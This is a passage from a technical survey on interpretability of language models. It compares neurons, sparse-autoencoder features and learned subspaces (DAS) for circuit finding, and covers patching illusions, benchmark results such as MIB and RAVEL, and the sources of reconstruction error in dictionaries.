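1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, reading the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
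3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

The search found 67 features, of which Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant. One of those 55 responded to words about women in biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". One of the features they kept responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

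The table gives results on the balanced set, in per cent. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions would match gender about 50 per cent of the time. The last column gives accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst.

| Method | Right profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
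| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Marks and colleagues could not complete a version of SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. One, for example, seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to words containing capital letters or numbers. They therefore used the balanced data, which SHIFT did not have, to choose the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Even with this advantage, removing the neurons worked much less well than SHIFT.

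However, these neurons were again coordinates of output vectors. Removing only 55 units also disadvantages the neurons if the gender signal is spread over many coordinates, as the signal for grammatical number was. The same problem affects Marks and colleagues' interpretability ratings, in which the most influential features for this task scored 81.5 out of 100 and the most influential neurons scored 36.0. Arora and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, so it is unclear how well a person could carry out SHIFT with hidden neurons.

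Later tests suggest that the task was also too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that 10 of the 55 features came from the token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. Removing only those 10 gave 85.6 per cent accuracy, and 72.3 per cent for the worst group, compared with 84 and 58.5 per cent when only the other 45 were removed. Features that can only detect particular words could therefore provide most of the benefit.

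The post also describes a method that uses no features. It deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trains a classifier on the biased data. With activations from an earlier layer than Marks and colleagues used, the classifier reached 93.7 per cent accuracy overall and 89.2 per cent for the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from their layer, accuracy was 86.5 per cent, below their result.

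Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas a person applying SHIFT can discover this while inspecting the features. The post argues that biographies are a poor test of whether features separate the concepts a model computes, because gender is visible in single words. It does not reject SHIFT, and notes that similar methods have since done well on more complex, though still artificial, datasets.

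### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They found groups of features for each step, including one for Texas, which the prompt does not mention. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore seems to identify the state first and use it to find the capital.

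Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using RelP, they selected every neuron that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the five most likely next words, leaving out 12 neurons that are active on almost any text. This gave 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

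| Group | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | One responds to Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | One responds to statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | One responds mainly to Houston, the other to various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Located in layers 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | All have "capital" in their descriptions |
| Say Austin | 3 | One promotes or responds to words ending in "un" |

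To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of all the neurons in a group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "State". Suppressing the two Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

The neuron experiment is weaker evidence because Arora and colleagues chose the multiplier separately for each group and only strengthened, weakened or reversed signals that were already present. Replacing Texas with California is a harder test because it must produce one particular new answer, whereas suppressing Texas only has to change the answer to something suitable. Repeating the California test with neurons would show whether a few neurons can represent a state's identity, or whether the 234 neurons outside the six groups also contribute.

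Arora and colleagues found one neuron that had a consistent effect across 50 similar questions. It belongs to the "Say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By multiplying its activation by a number between 0 and 2, they could make the model name the state instead of the capital on most of the questions. A single neuron can therefore control one step of a calculation, although the experiment did not test what else this neuron does.

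Another example is addition, where Ameisen and colleagues had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that depend on the last digit of a sum. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 10,000 addition problems and measured how well each neuron's contribution separated sums with a given last digit from all others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 are perfect. For every digit, they found at least one neuron that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. A neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, which has no special role in decimal addition, and found none.

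The automatic description of the neuron for sums ending in 1 is about the word "and" before lists. This description may be poor. If it is accurate, the neuron is polysemantic, with one role in arithmetic and another in ordinary text, even though its role in addition is almost perfectly clear. Tracing a single task cannot show which is the case.

### Do circuits recur, and are they specific to a task?

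A circuit can account for a model's performance and still explain little about the task, for example if different units matter for each prompt or if unrelated tasks depend on the same units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, measured both problems in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

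For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the units by estimated effect and took the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they set a circuit to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

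$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that removing the circuits for other tasks does as much damage as removing the task's own circuit.

| Units | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components (attention heads and MLP layers) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

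Reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the gap is the mean. The contrast in specificity also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. Few neurons recurred, but removing those that did lowered accuracy by about half of its normal level, beyond the loss from removing a random set of the same size. The main exception was the indirect-object task, where removing the recurring neurons did not change accuracy.

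The contrast is partly due to the size of the units. An MLP layer counts as recurring across prompts, or as shared between tasks, even if each prompt or task uses different neurons within it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it has a general role.

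Low reuse of neurons is also less surprising for some tasks than for others. The science questions draw on many different facts, so one would expect different neurons to matter for each question. Arora and colleagues' sentences all tested the same grammar rule with fixed templates, which may be why about 200 neurons were enough for them. Li and Subramani selected tens of thousands of neurons per prompt, and many of these probably had little effect. But even when they selected only the top 1 per cent, neurons were reused far less than components.

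The search method also affected which circuit was found, and at the level of components it mattered more than the task. For the same task, the component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no units in common. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

### Features compared with neurons in Gemma-2-2B

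Li and Subramani repeated their tests with residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, keeping the error terms fixed. Features behaved much more like neurons than like components:

| Units | Number in the model | Mean reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 234 | Over 90% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

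Features recurred more often than neurons on five of the six tasks, but most of the difference in the average came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. Without addition, the averages would be about 12.6 and 10.5 per cent. The difference on addition is notable because one might expect a model to use the same procedure on every addition prompt. Li and Subramani tried a larger dictionary on three tasks, and it did not increase reuse on any of them.

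In the indirect-object task, a feature can recur across prompts yet be irrelevant to the answer. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, whereas removing each prompt's most influential features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

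The average task circuit contained 226 features or 2,242 neurons, yet removing either set did similar damage. Part of this tenfold difference comes from the selection rule. Li and Subramani kept the top 10 per cent of all neurons on each prompt, about 24,000, but only the top 10 per cent of features whose activation differed between the paired prompts, about 1,100 to 3,100. The features also came from the residual stream, which includes the attention heads' output, whereas the neurons came only from the MLP layers. The comparison therefore supports the claim that features give a more compact description, but does not provide a precise estimate of how much more compact.

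These results count against the claim that features are cleaner than neurons, meaning that removing them interferes less with other behaviours. If neurons mixed unrelated variables much more than features do, removing a task's neurons should have damaged other tasks more than removing its features did. In Gemma-2-2B, the damage was about the same, and it was substantial in both cases. On the four tasks with a clear specificity gap, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 26 to 31 per cent of its normal level.

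However, a circuit can be specific even if its individual neurons are not. Each of the 2,242 neurons might also contribute to one unrelated behaviour, with these contributions spread over hundreds of behaviours. Removing all the neurons would then greatly impair the chosen task but only slightly impair each of the others, so a test on five other tasks could miss these other roles. Testing whether individual neurons or features are specific would require removing them one at a time and measuring the effects over a wide range of text.

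## Subspaces found with labels, and when patching them misleads

Neurons and dictionary features exist before an experimenter chooses a behaviour to study. An experimenter can also start with a hypothesis about one variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence, and use labelled examples to search for the directions that encode it. These directions span a learned subspace, and the experimenter can swap its contents between prompts to change that variable alone.

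### Predicting the effect of a swap

Interchange interventions are a form of activation patching in which a simple algorithm predicts what each swap should do. *MIB* explains them with two-digit addition. Suppose a model adds as people do on paper, by carrying a one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If an experimenter copies only the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

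The theory behind them is causal abstraction, which defines when an algorithm is an accurate simplified description of a network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, and swap both using the same pair of inputs. If the outputs agree for every possible swap, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. In practice, they report the share of swaps for which the outputs agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

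Their worked example is a small network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network stores the two inputs as separate variables. Take (0, 1) as the target and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first variable from the source should change the answer to "true", but copying $h_1$ gives hidden activations of (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

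The hypothesis is nevertheless correct. The hidden activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, swap the first coordinate and restore the rotation, we get (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it:

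1. Write down an algorithm for the task and choose one of its variables.
2. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable, and start with a random rotation $R$.
3. For many pairs of inputs, rotate both activations, copy the first $k$ coordinates from the source to the target, and rotate back.
4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent until the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
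5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

If $D$ is a matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new activation is

$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions the variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

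Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small networks that judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. The natural algorithm works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. In the first layer, learned subspaces for these two variables reached up to 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60 per cent. Accuracy for a rival hypothesis, that the network stores the identity of the first object, never exceeded 55 per cent, where chance is 50.

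Even a perfect score may not show whether a subspace stores the variable itself or the information it is computed from. In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that scored 100 per cent for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A further search inside that subspace found a representation of the individual words that scored 97 to 98 per cent. The network was therefore storing the two words there, and swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. The same check on the equality networks found no such representation of the objects.

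Unlike a sparse autoencoder, DAS requires a hypothesis, labelled pairs and a new search for each variable, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". It therefore cannot find a variable that nobody thought of. But its rotation loses no information, so there is no error term, and it is trained directly on the causal effect that the experimenter cares about. A sparse autoencoder is trained only to rebuild activations from few features, and may never give the variable its own feature. However, because DAS optimises for an effect on the output, the search may produce that effect through a mechanism that the model does not use.

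### How a patch can create a pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this danger an interpretability illusion. A layer with two coordinates is enough to show it. Suppose input A gives the activation (1, 0), input B gives (−1, 0), and the output reads only the second coordinate. The output is 0 for both inputs, so this layer has no influence on how the model distinguishes them. The experimenter patches from A into B along a direction $v$ of length 1:

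$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

| What the experimenter copies from A into B | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

Along the diagonal direction, A has the value $1/\sqrt{2}$ and B has $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's activation. The size of the patch comes from the first coordinate, where A and B differ, but its effect on the output comes from the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate disconnected, because no later computation uses it, and the second dormant, because it could affect the output but does not vary between these inputs. An experimenter who saw only the last row of the table would conclude that the diagonal direction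 carries the information that distinguishes A from B.

MLP layers have many directions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, or three quarters, have no effect on the layer's output. If a variable passes through the residual stream, the neurons will usually vary with it in some of those directions, even when the layer isn't involved in the task. Makelov and colleagues expect an illusory direction in nearly every MLP layer between two components exchanging a variable.

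### Indirect objects and facts

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. In this task, S-inhibition heads send later name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that an MLP layer between these two groups of heads contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position among this layer's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and tested on names, objects and sentence templates that the search had not used.

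The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the model's preference on average, and a larger one reverses it. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the model switched to the wrong name.

| What was patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
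| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The third row is the test that Makelov and colleagues propose. They split a direction into a part that doesn't affect later computation and a part that does, then patch along only the second part. This removed most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the residual stream. They also compare how much activations vary along each part, since a dormant part should hardly vary. In the MLP layer, the first part separated the two name orders much better than the second.

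Two further results support this. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, so the layer was not supplying the position signal. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream closely matched the one to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions. All updates at a token pass through the residual stream, so no earlier signal can bypass a patch there. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in such bottlenecks and checking how other components write to and read from the direction.

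In GPT-2 XL, they looked for single directions that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They found such directions in MLP layers, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing.

Makelov and colleagues also connected these directions to ROME, the weight-editing method that Meng and colleagues used to confirm causal tracing. ROME adds a matrix of the form $ab^\top$ to an MLP layer's output weights, which adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output for neuron activations $x$. An intervention along one direction also adds a fixed vector scaled by a projection of $x$. In layers 20 to 35, such interventions could closely imitate ROME's edits. Without the ignored part, the imitations raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent of the possible increase.

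This could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. An edit can activate a dormant pathway, whatever the layer normally does. This is acceptable for an edit, which is supposed to change the model, but the edit's success does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see the results as facts about the geometry of activations, and argue that a direction can faithfully describe a network even if later computation ignores part of that direction. An ordinary patch of a single neuron has the same property.

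Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It maps an input $x$ to hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third coordinate as carrying the signal and $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ as illusory, although patching either one from another input $x'$ makes the network output $x'$. The component of the third coordinate's direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector gives only 20 per cent of the full effect, so the third coordinate would also fail the proposed test.

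The accepted direction's effect falls to 20 per cent only if the vector is left at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length restores the full effect. Rescaling does the same for the illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the accepted one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate the two here. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer would exchange the two directions' roles. The example is weaker evidence about an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, whose output depends on 768 directions.

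Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They consider an interchange accuracy of 4 per cent in the MLP layer a failure to find anything. They had obtained about 85 per cent with Alpaca, even on prompts unlike those used for training. The reduction in logit difference can also exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, it halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three with effects of this size would together switch the answer.

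The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Many directions could make the model return the source's answer for that pair without generalising to any other landmark. The indirect-object experiment does not have this weakness.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object search, they got nearly the same results, with 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer. They found that the position signal entered mainly through that layer's attention heads, whose combined output scored 48 per cent. No single head scored above zero, and the two most important heads together scored under 20 per cent.

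The two groups therefore agree on where DAS works well in this task, but they still disagree about the weak direction in the MLP layer. It could be a by-product of the geometry, or the layer could contain two subspaces that both carry name position and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely, because it would have to occur in almost every such layer and even with random weights. Under either explanation, the layer as a whole does not supply the position signal in an ordinary run, and that matters more for locating a behaviour than which explanation is correct.

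### Activations that the model never produces

In the two-coordinate example, neither input produces the patched activation (0, 1). Zeroing an attention head or clamping a feature far above its usual strength can cause the same problem.

Swapping activations between real prompts can create a combination of values that may not occur on any real prompt, even though each value does separately. *MIB* repeats the usual argument that swapping is safer because a component then only takes values it would actually take, but this holds only for each value separately. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all of a model's activations for some class of inputs lie within a distance $r$ of a centre. If the source is at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and the target at $(0, r)$, copying the first coordinate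 from source to target gives $(r, r)$, which is outside this region, at a distance of about $1.41r$. With enough swaps, some result will fall outside the region for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem for three methods: shifting activations by the difference between two averages, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations were further from natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other. The autoencoder's reconstructions differed this much even with no feature clamped, which is another reason to keep the error term.

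Such a departure is harmless if later computation ignores it. The harmful cases are those in which it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units, whose activations add up to a score. A score above 0 means class A. Each class has two possible inputs, and the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to the inputs of class B:

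| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The shift moves both B inputs into class A, as intended, but for the first it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The average of the two A inputs would score 0 in this network, so even an average activation can be abnormal for the network.

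A side effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extension of this example, the network can choose a third class, C, if a context signal is strong enough. Natural inputs never lead to C while the signal is below 1, but after the shift, the first B input leads to C once the signal exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only weaker signals would see the expected answer every time. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying an intervention in varied contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from their natural range.

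They also propose a partial remedy for DAS, a training penalty that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, the penalty cut the gap from 0.032 to 0.007 on their distance measure, and the learned subspaces transferred better to new classes. A smaller gap makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

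*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, tries to automate the warning. It records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation $a$ if

$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)} > 2$$

It then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the model's output. Both rules are crude. If the natural activations follow a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, a typical one is about 28 units from the mean by this formula, so the threshold would flag almost everything. A successful patch should also have a large effect, so the size of the effect cannot show whether the pathway is natural.

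### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction also permits more flexible maps. Such a map could find a variable that a network might encode along a curve, for example. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly speaking, the activation then still identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can calculate the variable itself instead of finding it in the network.

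Their experiments support this. With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task, which they cannot perform. The smallest Pythia models also fail at the task, yet could be aligned with an algorithm that solves it. In the equality task, DAS had found the two variables much more easily in the first layer than in later ones, but this difference vanished with more powerful maps. A high score is therefore informative only if the map is too simple to produce it by itself.

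Restricting the map to rotations largely avoids the problem, but assumes that the network encodes its variables along straight directions. Even with this restriction, when Geiger and colleagues ran ordinary DAS on random networks, accuracy stayed at chance in small ones but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. But they found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as language models were trained, so a map's complexity may reveal something about what a model has learned.

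### Comparing neurons, features and learned subspaces

The fairest comparison gives each method the same variable and counts how often a swap changes only that variable. *RAVEL* (2024) does this with facts about entities such as cities. Swapping the country of Paris should change the model's answer about its country but not its answer about its language. *RAVEL* tested five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and a version of DAS trained to meet both requirements at once did best.

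*MIB* includes part of this dataset in a broader benchmark with two tracks. The circuit track scores how well a method finds the components and connections behind a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on both tracks. Three teams entered the circuit track, and no method won overall. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, averaging four scoring methods produced the circuits that best promoted the right answer, scoring 2.43 against 1.85 for EAP-IG. Other entries matched the full model's behaviour most closely, but the difference was small (0.02 against 0.03, where 0 is a perfect match).

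The second track concerns variables. Each method transforms an activation, usually from the residual stream, into a list of coordinates and selects which to swap. DAS learns the coordinates. For sparse autoencoders and raw activations, *MIB* uses labelled examples to learn which existing coordinates to include, so all the methods have some supervision. The table shows percentage interchange accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last column is a competition entry that adds a simple nonlinear function to DAS.

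| Variable | DAS | Raw coordinates | SAE features | Whole activation | Nonlinear DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) | 84 (89) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) | 70 (79) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) | – |
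| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) | 53 (65) |

On the city questions, half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50. Compared with that baseline, features barely isolated a city's country. In Gemma-2-2B, DAS, raw coordinates and features ranked in the same order on all three city variables. For the carry in addition, *MIB* finds only faint signs of success in Llama and none in Gemma, so these models may not add by carrying.

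DAS has an advantage because it is trained to maximise the measure on which *MIB* tests it, so *MIB* treats the DAS score as a target for methods that learn their features without labels. Comparing SAE features with raw coordinates is more informative, because both went through the same selection, and the features did slightly worse. *MIB* concludes that features are no better than "neurons", but it uses that word for any coordinate of an activation. The experiment did not include the hidden units of MLP layers, which gave far smaller circuits than output coordinates in Arora and colleagues' tests. It also used one public set of dictionaries for each model, so a better dictionary might change the result.

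On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, *MIB* tried to separate the position of the repeated name from the name itself in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. It measured the squared error in predicting the logit difference after a swap. For position, the error was 2.20 with DAS, 2.22 with raw coordinates and 2.45 with whole heads. For the name, the errors were 2.08, 2.35 and 2.82. The subspace learned by DAS was therefore clearly better than raw coordinates for the name, but barely better for position.

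The nonlinear entries scored highest on the city variables when Arad and colleagues published the standings in November 2025, but only one team had entered this track. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible map may have learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and ask for further controls. The entry in the table uses only a fixed nonlinear function after the rotation, and did about as well as a more powerful version with an extra trained network. That makes the concern less pressing for the simpler entry, though running it on a model with random weights would test this more directly.

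## How dictionary features fall short as units

In the *MIB* benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders isolated variables slightly less well than raw coordinates did. Studies of the autoencoders have found several faults that may contribute to this. Some arise from training a dictionary, so neurons don't have them. Others affect any unit that researchers choose or label by looking at what activates it.

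### How much a reconstruction loses

One way to test a dictionary is to replace a model's activations with their reconstructions, leaving out the error term, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. The reconstruction preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance by a common measure, but GPT-4's loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

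The two figures differ so much because the common measure uses a very damaged model as its baseline:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with reconstructions is 2.18. The score is then 9.82/10, or 98.2 per cent. Late in training, even a large increase in computation lowers the loss only a little, so a rise of 0.18 can cancel the gains from most of the training. This makes high scores hard to interpret on their own, including the 97 to 99 per cent that *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports for dictionaries of about 16,000 features.

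Breaking up a model's weights instead of its activations also produces a rebuilt model that performs worse than the original. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the original model had a loss of 2.71, and a model rebuilt from parts of its weights had a loss between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers chose which parts to switch off. When they switched parts off at random, the rebuilt model did about as well as the original had after 27 per cent of its training.

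Keeping the error term avoids this loss but leaves part of the behaviour unexplained, whereas neurons leave no such remainder.

### What the error contains

If a dictionary's reconstruction error consists of features it has not learned, each with its own direction, a linear map should predict much of that error from the original activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted such maps for public dictionaries of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The maps explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was even more predictable, and large dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as small ones.

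As dictionaries grew, the rest of the error stayed about the same size in the middle layers, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on this part, the reconstruction was worse and the features were less interpretable than when they trained one on the predictable part. This remaining error still raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries will not remove it. Gao and colleagues also found that they could fit a curve to their results better by assuming that some error would remain however large the dictionary became.

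Earlier experiments on GPT-2 small suggested that reconstruction errors were unusually harmful, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that random directions are a poor comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They instead moved each activation along the difference between two other activations. The effect of this change was generally closer to the effect of the reconstruction, and the two were nearly equal in layer 6, though the match varied by layer. This suggests that the errors do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size.

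### Attempts to reduce the error

Ordinary dictionary training penalises reconstruction errors by size, whether or not they affect the model's predictions. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) introduced end-to-end training, which also penalises changes in the model's output. This requires running the model throughout training, which takes a lot of compute. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added the output penalty only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the rise in loss caused by reconstruction errors by 20 to 50 per cent, usually matching or beating full end-to-end training.

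The resulting features were not consistently better units. For ReLU autoencoders, Karvonen's method improved scores for changing one fact about an entity without affecting others, but lowered scores for removing an irrelevant signal from a classifier. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving activations along end-to-end features affected GPT-2's output no more than moving them along ordinary features.

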